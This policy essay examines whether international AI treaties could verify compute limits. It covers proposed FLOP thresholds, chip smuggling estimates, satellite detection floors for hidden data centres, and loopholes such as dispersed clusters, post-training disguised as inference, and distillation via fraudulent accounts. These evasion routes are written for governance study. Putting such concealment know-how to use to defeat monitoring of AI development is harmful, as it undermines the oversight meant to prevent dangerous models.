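The institute looked at existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The institute did not think that even the frontier models of the time, which were larger, were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below all of these, partly because it expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, and by then better methods would let a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produce a more capable model. Larger runs are easier to notice, which favors a higher limit, but the institute gave this little weight.

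Its lower tier starts at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to use that much compute by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue more for using compute as a measure than for any particular amount of it. Regulators can measure compute objectively and act on it early, and they already have rules that use it. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, as it stood in April 2025, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These are good reasons to choose a familiar number, but they don't show that anything dangerous happens at that amount of compute.

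Aguirre expects AI that matches people in every area to design better versions of itself, and he thinks a race to build it would end either in a catastrophic war or with AI in control. That is a reason to stop somewhere short of such a system, but it doesn't by itself lead to the figure of 10<sup>27</sup>.

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil recommended a moratorium above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues chose two years later. They reasoned that the vast majority of AI development needed far less, while some systems already used as much computing power as a human brain and new techniques were making models more dangerous at any given level of compute. Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, which is meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years, sets a limit a thousand times higher. If both limits were estimates of the level at which training becomes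 dangerous, the later one should have been lower, because better methods had made it possible to train equally capable models with less compute. Perhaps the largest commercial models had grown so much that a ban far below their level had become hard to propose, but that is a guess.

All these numbers are treaty limits, not estimates of how large a run must be to matter militarily. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, presents such thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that may be risky and need further examination. Such a filter is meant to catch some harmless models too, so a run just over the limit need not matter strategically.

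### From operations to chips

Monitors look for chips and buildings, so it helps to convert these limits into hardware. Take the H100's rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and assume again that a training run gets 40 per cent of it. (Scher and colleagues give the rating more exactly as 989 trillion in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.) A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. One H100 therefore performs

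10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year.

That amount of work is one chip-year. Dividing a training run by it gives the number of chip-years the run needs.

| Size of training run | H100 chip-years | H100s needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 80 | 160 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8,000 | 16,000 |
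| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 80,000 | 160,000 |

These figures are approximate. A skilled team might get 50 per cent of its chips' rated speed and a less skilled one 25, which would change the number of chips needed by a factor of two. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so this uncertainty hardly affects the comparison.

The table includes a row for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because that is the largest published estimate of the compute used to train a single model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, made the estimate in 2025 for xAI's Grok 4. There seem to be no comparable estimates for the closed models released in 2026, whose developers don't disclose their training compute. The true record is probably higher by now, so Grok 4's figure is best treated as a lower bound on the compute a leading developer can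 use.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 160 chips that could break their limit in six months would cost $5 million, and the 160,000 chips for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would cost $5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Renting is cheaper for a single run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost around a million dollars. A medium-sized company could break the lowest limit, but only a government or one of the largest technology companies could break the highest.

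Some proposals also cap processing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second for *A Narrow Path*, the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s. If that cap applies to a training cluster, a developer who obeyed it would need nearly eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish much sooner would have to break the speed cap long before reaching the limit on total compute, so monitors could look for an oversized cluster instead of waiting for a finished run.

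### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster performs about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year by the conversion above, so it would take five years to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup>.

Their own figure is two years. They assume that the chips achieve 50 per cent of their rated speed and that the developer uses FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in FP16. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Their draft treaty counts operations either as performed or as their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't count each 8-bit operation as half an operation.

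The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls two years unprecedented for a training run and thinks somebody might notice. The run would use a quarter of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download today. Matching Grok 4 would take the same 16 chips about 2,500 years at the slower rate.

The lower tier is much easier to break. Sixteen H100s reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days, or a week on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Above that threshold, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give access to the data, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in writing. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore violate the agreement in under three weeks by failing to report a run, but the violation would clearly have no strategic importance.

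Scher and colleagues presumably designed the 16-chip rule around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, rather than today's frontier, because they expect smaller runs to become more dangerous. A 16-chip cluster would take five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a 64-chip cluster would take 15 months. If models as large as Grok 4 have not caused a catastrophe, the rule may be too strict for now, since 16 chips would need thousands of years to reproduce one and even 64 chips would need about 600.

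A government could also own many small clusters. Ten of them would hold 160 chips, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six months if they worked together. The draft treaty forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or do a job jointly. It also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster. But slow connections are becoming less of an obstacle. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which a model trained across separate groups of chips needed a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required and performed about as well. The 16-chip rule is a reasonable barrier to a private owner with one rack of chips, but a much weaker one to a government willing to scatter its chips.

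### Thousands of chips for several months

Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for large-scale AI compute use, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. They chose this scope so that monitors could oversee frontier models and their mass deployment without intruding on smaller projects.

In the units used here, 2,000 H100s running for three months perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 5,000 running for six months perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The scope therefore begins around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This fits the licensing tier in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* fairly well, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP falls far inside the scope. But a developer could break the 10<sup>24</sup> limit with 160 chips in six months, and a run that small is well outside the scope. An agreement with that limit would need methods that work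 at a smaller scale.

Small violations are hard to find with random checks, even in a data centre that inspectors already know about. Suppose a developer declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work to see whether the results match. If a secret run makes up a fraction *f* of the pieces and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of checking at least one secret piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a tenth of the work is secret, 100 checks will almost certainly find some of it. If a thousandth is secret, 100 checks have about a 10 per cent chance of finding any, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

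That calculation is generous because it assumes that honest work always passes. AI chips do not always give the same answer when they repeat a calculation, a problem that Baker and colleagues discuss. If one honest piece in a hundred fails to match, a secret run that takes up a thousandth of the work raises the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Inspectors would need tens of thousands of checks to distinguish this from chance, and an accusation based on a few mismatches would probably be false.

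Measuring a data centre's total computing has the same weakness. One method in the RAND paper uses power meters and other sensors to estimate this total and compares it with what the owner declared. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year. If the estimate is off by 1 per cent, more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could go undetected, which is over ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take up about 80 per cent of the data centre's year, which is too much for any plausible measurement error to hide.

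Better instruments would reduce the error. Baker and colleagues expect that security features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins, though they list unsolved problems with these features too. Until such features exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors' physical access to the chips.

### Which limits leave a margin?

A training limit leaves a margin if a developer can exceed it without producing a model that changes the military balance. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP leaves the widest margin. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by the middle of 2025. With 2025 methods, a secret run at twice the limit would produce a model weaker than ones already in use. Matching Grok 4 with those methods would take 500 times the limit. That would require 80,000 H100s for six months, compared with 160 for a run at the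 limit.

Monitors could then miss many small breaches without missing an important one. If they reliably found only runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more, they would miss breaches of up to ten times the limit, but they would still find a run the size of Grok 4's, which is 50 times larger than the smallest run they could detect.

A prohibition at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP leaves less room, but the limit is still a factor of 50 below Grok 4. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the factor falls to five. Runs above 10<sup>25</sup>, the European threshold, are also becoming common, and Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded it by the end of 2028 if development continues. A secret model just above 10<sup>25</sup> would be similar in size to many others, and a minor breach when measured relative to them.

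A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> leaves no margin, at least on the published figures. It is twice the estimate for Grok 4, so a developer who broke it would be training one of the largest models in the world, possibly the largest, and monitors could hardly dismiss the violation as a technicality. The limit may be even less adequate on the absolute yardstick, because models trained below it could already be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted, in explaining its own figure, that some AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If the largest of those models took about as much compute as Grok 4, a country could build something similar or larger without reaching the limit.

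The licensing tier in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* is meant to deal with this. A developer who secretly trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not break the ban, but would break the rule that runs above 10<sup>25</sup> need a licence. In these two proposals, the margin lies above the licensing line, so monitors would have to treat an unlicensed run as seriously as a prohibited one, rather than watch only for runs of 10<sup>27</sup>.

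All these margins depend on the assumption that a dangerous model needs at least as much compute as the models people already use. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation thought 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could do that much in about 27 hours at full speed. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce a limit that low in practice, so a plan should not depend on enforcing one. If the figure is right, even the strictest proposal here permits 10,000 times as much compute as a superintelligence would need. The figure is far below anything the four proposals assume, but the institute could not use scaling laws to refute it, for the same reason it could not use them to justify 10<sup>24</sup>.

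## How many hidden or diverted chips would matter, and could they be found?

A country that wants to train a model in secret needs unmonitored chips. It can hold some back when an AI agreement begins, or acquire more later without the monitors' knowledge. No such agreement exists, so the closest evidence comes from American export controls. These have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have violated them on a large scale.

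### The chips that went to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, a third of China's, and roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

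Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways because smugglers don't publish records. One estimate is based on chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on purchases of smuggled chips inside China.

Epoch collected allegations by prosecutors and journalists from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how many chips left the supply chain. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases remain allegations, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth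 of servers reached China.

Epoch then made a deduction for false or exaggerated claims and a more important addition for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch expects smuggling to resemble these because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. It allowed for a detection rate anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote puts the upper end at 60). Before any deduction, 282,000 alleged chips would imply about 350,000 smuggled chips at a rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 chips.

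To estimate how many chips buyers in China received, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gives a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch blended the two results and gave more weight to the first.

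The agreement between the two methods is only somewhat reassuring. Each gives a range about a factor of ten wide, so the two were very likely to overlap. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were lower but within Epoch's range. They aren't independent checks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch adapted the CNAS method for its grey-market estimate.

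The estimate of 660,000 chips does not measure the size of a secret programme. Smuggling these chips broke American law, not a treaty, and reselling them is legal in China. If China joined an AI agreement, it could declare every smuggled chip and comply fully. A Chinese firm that buys 300 chips from a dealer probably wants to build products rather than hide from inspectors. The estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which American rules generally allow.

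The estimate is more useful for showing how little outsiders know about China's chips. An agreement would begin with each side declaring how many chips it has. American monitors would have to check China's declaration against an estimate with a range 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so a declaration that left out 200,000 would look plausible. The INF Treaty began with a similar uncertainty about undeclared Soviet missiles.

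### One per cent of a growing stock

Epoch's percentages imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. Suppose the world's stock grows tenfold.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 22 million | Share of 220 million | Training compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
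| 220,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 660,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 8.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 2,200,000 | 10% | 1% | 2.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |

If the world's stock of chips grows tenfold, a cheat who hides 1 per cent of it goes from 220,000 chips to 2.2 million. The hidden programme is about as strong relative to its rivals as before, because they also have ten times as many chips, but in absolute terms it can now train a model with ten times the compute. If the cheat instead keeps 100,000 chips throughout, the programme falls further behind its rivals each year but can still train the same models.

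A monitoring target set as a percentage of all chips therefore suits an agreement whose parties mainly fear being overtaken. If they fear a dangerous model in anyone's hands, they need a limit on the number of hidden chips, which becomes harder to meet as the total stock grows. To keep that number below 100,000, monitors must account for about 99.5 per cent of 22 million chips, but about 99.95 per cent of 220 million. If they accounted for only 99.5 per cent of the larger stock, they could miss 1.1 million chips.

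However, a cheat must keep diverting new chips to maintain a hidden stock equal to 1 per cent of a growing total. If monitors can track every new chip from the factory, the cheat has only the chips it hid at the beginning.

### Plan A's missing 1.5 per cent

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it predicts they will do. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put old and new chips in data centres that each side can audit. They then let AI improve at an agreed pace.

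Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the project expects to be able to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The figure is second-hand. Alexander attributes it to the plan's supplement on covert projects, and although he wrote some of the plan, he is not a listed author and his post gives only his own opinions.

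Alexander is also unclear about what the 98.5 per cent is a share of, applying it first to all existing chips and later to China's. On Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents of the world's stock or about 30,000 of China's. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest limit anyone has proposed, would take three months with the larger number and more than two and a half years with the smaller. Members of the project seem to have the larger scale in mind. They have estimated that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and one branch of their scenario has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million.

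According to Alexander, the project calculates that a country which hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. The main reason is that compute drives progress and the hidden programme would have very little of it. The plan also has legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips rather than inventing better algorithms, because a new algorithm could leak to the hidden programme, while a monitored chip is much harder to steal.

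This argument relies mostly on comparing a cheater's programme with the monitored ones. A programme with 500,000 chips could break every proposed training limit within a couple of months, but Plan A tolerates this because the monitored programmes would be far ahead.

The argument weakens if those programmes stop making progress. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a commenter suggested destroying the chip factories and many existing chips so that nobody could restart the race quickly. A member of the project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A but might confer one after such a demolition, because the secret programme could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms while everyone else had stopped, and end up a few years from superintelligence. The member did not think the outcome was obvious. Hidden warheads also matter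 more when arsenals are smaller, but unlike a secret AI programme, they do not become more capable over time.

Even under Plan A, "more than a decade" is not guaranteed. One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act. The author thinks the agreement is more likely to collapse for other reasons, and puts the chance of that at about 50 per cent in the first ten years. Both figures are judgements, but a one-in-five risk of what verification is meant to prevent would have alarmed the senators who questioned Nitze.

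Plan A's tracking target looks optimistic. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 3 per cent of the world's compute, twice Plan A's estimate for all the chips that tracking would miss. Smuggled chips also have the worst records, since a manufacturer's list of customers may lead only to a front company. Chinese officials could help to find them, but the plan is supposed to work even if China cheats as hard as it can. However, two governments that can demand documents and send inspectors should be better at finding them than researchers who depend on indictments and newspaper articles.

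### Following new chips

New chips should be easier to track. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to an inspected data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

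The smuggling cases show why monitors need to track chips after they leave the factory. The Supermicro and Megaspeed chips left the manufacturer legally and allegedly disappeared after the sale. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes Plan A's rules, which require factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections. Buyers also need permission to resell chips. He compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. The paperwork is similar, though some controlled medicines still reach people without a prescription.

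A cheater with no supply of new chips would also see its old ones fail. The commenter who proposed demolishing the factories had the impression that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that unmeasured estimate is roughly right, most chips hidden in 2027 would have failed by the early 2030s unless their owner used them sparingly.

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes ordinary computers and phones, which are probably a poor substitute for AI chips. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many without anyone noticing.

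### Finding a hidden site

Monitors can look for hidden chips by tracing who owns them or by searching sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

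They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because knowing who owns a chip does not mean knowing where it is. Anyone tracing Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would have found an owner for all of them, including the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites. The data centres that Epoch has identified house about three million AI chips, only 15 per cent of the world's total. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find many more.

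Monitors can look for large buildings with unusual cooling. Epoch AI's open database, *AI data centers*, relies on satellite images and permits, and Epoch has estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of power, nearly all of which turns into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such a site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but typically needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

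Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure depends on one small open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study didn't test sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or about 3,000 to 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They add that it doesn't show that sites below 10,000 chips are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

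The study may also make the task look easier than it is, because recognising a data centre in a picture is simpler than deciding which pictures of a large country to examine. Power records can narrow the search if utilities share them, since an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts. But that estimate probably misses some data centres in China, and cryptocurrency miners and smelters also use a lot of electricity around the clock.

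All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government that wanted to hide one could disguise or suppress much of what monitors look for. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also say that nobody has studied concealment enough to be confident about this range. So the smallest single site that monitors could detect has around 10,000 chips if nobody hides it, and may have as many as 100,000 if somebody does.

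### Does the floor lie below the danger?

A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year. The table shows how long the site would take to reach each proposed limit and to match Grok 4.

| Training compute | Site with 10,000 H100s | Site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10 months | 1 month |
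| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

Suppose first that nobody conceals anything and each cheat has one site. A ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP then passes Nitze's test of size, because a site just too small for satellites to find would need eight years to break it, which is probably longer than the chips would last. But the same site could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month, so the two plans with this ban fail the test on their licensing rule, which may matter more than the ban.

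Such a site could far exceed limits of 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so monitors would miss violations of both. Whether those violations would be significant depends on how large a model must be to be dangerous. If only models somewhat larger than Grok 4 or beyond are dangerous, the site would need more than four years to train one with 2025 methods, and monitoring would be adequate for both agreements. But a government that considers any model above the limit dangerous must conclude that its monitors cannot protect it.

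An agreement meant only to give warning has an easier standard to meet. Ten thousand hidden chips would be 0.5 per cent of China's estimated stock, too few to overtake a rival with millions of chips. Even 100,000 would be only 5 per cent, although they could train a model the size of Grok 4 in five months. That would have been more worrying in 2024 than it is now, because other developers have had models of that size for more than a year.

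The results for the other agreements change if a government can hide chips. With 100,000 hidden chips, it can break the highest proposed limit in under ten months, and satellites alone would not be enough to enforce any of the four bans.

A government could also divide its chips among several sites. The detection floor of 10,000 chips is for one building, but the significance level applies to a country's whole hidden stock. Ten sites with 9,000 chips each might all escape notice and together hold 90,000. Training one model across them would be harder than training it in one place, but it is getting easier. To limit the total, monitors have to account for the chips themselves, and the published accounting could still leave about a million missing. A million H100s could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month. The detection floor for a country lies between the floor for one building and about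 a million chips, and public evidence does not narrow it much further.

### What people might reveal

People have to buy the chips, install them and write the programs that run on them, and any of these people might reveal that the chips exist. The United Nations brief lists legal protection for whistleblowers as a method of verification, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, which would serve a similar purpose. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the commenter who wanted to demolish the factories thought it more than 70 per cent likely that espionage would expose a covert project.

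Nobody has tested that figure, but it is more than double the 30 per cent chance of detection that Krass thought might deter a secret nuclear test, so it would be encouraging even if it were somewhat too high. If satellites had a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site and spies had a 70 per cent chance, and the two were independent, the site would escape both 15 per cent of the time. They probably aren't fully independent, since a government that is good at hiding buildings is likely to be good at keeping its staff quiet too.

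Staff are most useful as sources on larger programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources and satellite evidence become less useful at the same sizes. Whistleblower laws work best when a company is deceiving its own government. They offer much less protection to an engineer whose government runs the secret site, and who would have to trust foreign inspectors with her safety.

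Even so, human sources are harder for a government to predict than any instrument. It can work out roughly what a satellite will detect, but it can't be sure which of several hundred employees will talk. A tip also makes the other methods work better by giving analysts a place to look, which they lacked with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

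## Can cheating matter without a large training run?

The estimates so far assume that a cheater would train a new model from scratch. A cheater might instead improve an existing model, copy one, or get better results from one by using more compute to run it. None of these requires a large training run, so monitors who count only training compute would miss or underestimate them.

If such a violation leaves other evidence that monitors could find in time, then compute is an incomplete measure and monitors need to track something else as well. If there is no such evidence, or no response could deny the violator the benefit, then monitoring cannot meet Nitze's standard, whatever it measures.

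### Training a model and running it

A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold the weights of the top open models, which Barnett puts at about a terabyte.

A government would still need a lot of chips to use a model to attack thousands of networks at once or replace a large research staff. Monitors who count chips therefore learn something about how widely a country can use a model, even if they don't know how it got the model.

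### What anyone can download

A violation adds only what the violator could not have had without cheating. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a secret model adds little if it is no better than these open models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index used for this estimate, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

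By that estimate, a government that secretly trained a model six months behind its rival's best would have wasted the computing power, because it could have downloaded a better model.

Epoch's data also show that training compute tracks capability only loosely. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model released in January 2026, scores 148 on the index after about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training, while Grok 4 scores 147 after an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Methods had improved in the six months between their releases, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls Grok 4 probably inefficient for its size. Still, a cheater no longer needs 80,000 chips for six months to train a model as good as Grok 4.

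Open models may trail by more than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open models trail by about seven months. But the gap may have narrowed since May. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its open model Kimi K3 in July, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that the model ranked third on one independent index. All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released.

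An agreement would also change the baseline set by public models. While developers keep releasing open models, the baseline rises every few months and overtakes small secret programmes. A successful halt would freeze it, and a secret programme that kept improving would slowly move further ahead of it. A secret model can also be dangerous in absolute terms even if it is no better than the baseline. If a public model can already help an amateur make a pathogen, a secret model with the same ability adds little only because anyone can already get that help.

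### Further training of an existing model

After the first and usually longest stage of training, developers train a model further on narrower material, in a stage called post-training. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the model developer Zyphra, credits post-training with the real leaps in capability.

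Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. The rule covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Many of those models took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and their weights are public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could still limit how much people change them. Without the separate limit, a developer could download DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and legally train it with up to another 10<sup>24</sup>. The lower limit cuts the maximum additional training from a quarter of the original compute to a fortieth.

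A limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be hard to enforce by looking for chips. Sixteen H100s could reach it in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, or in six months at the slower rate used earlier. At that slower rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach it in three days and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues think it unclear whether authorities could find 1,000 chips, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

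Monitors might also miss a violation at a declared data centre. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. This is the same kind of work as answering customers, so monitors could mistake much of the run for ordinary use. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

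There seem to be no good public figures for how much capability a given amount of further training adds, so the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is as much of a gamble as the limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A large improvement would probably take many failed experiments as well as one successful run. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Companies that copy others might need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI calls its evidence on this inconclusive. If a cheat has to hide a whole research programme, further training is a reason to count all the programme's compute rather than just the largest run's, but it does not show that the standard is wrong.

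### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its model Claude. Anthropic says they obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are a company's claims about its competitors, though they are fairly specific.

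Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all the exchanges, could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It compares this with the 20 billion in a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token. The table applies this to a model with 32 billion parameters.

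| Text used for training | Tokens | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 1.4 days |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset | 20 billion | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 1 week |
| Exchanges with Claude, low estimate | 150 billion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 7 weeks |
| Exchanges with Claude, high estimate | 400 billion | 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 20 weeks |

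Every row is within Scher and colleagues' post-training limit, and the first two are too small for the agreement to require any notice. The figures leave out the compute that the stronger model's owner supplies to generate the answers.

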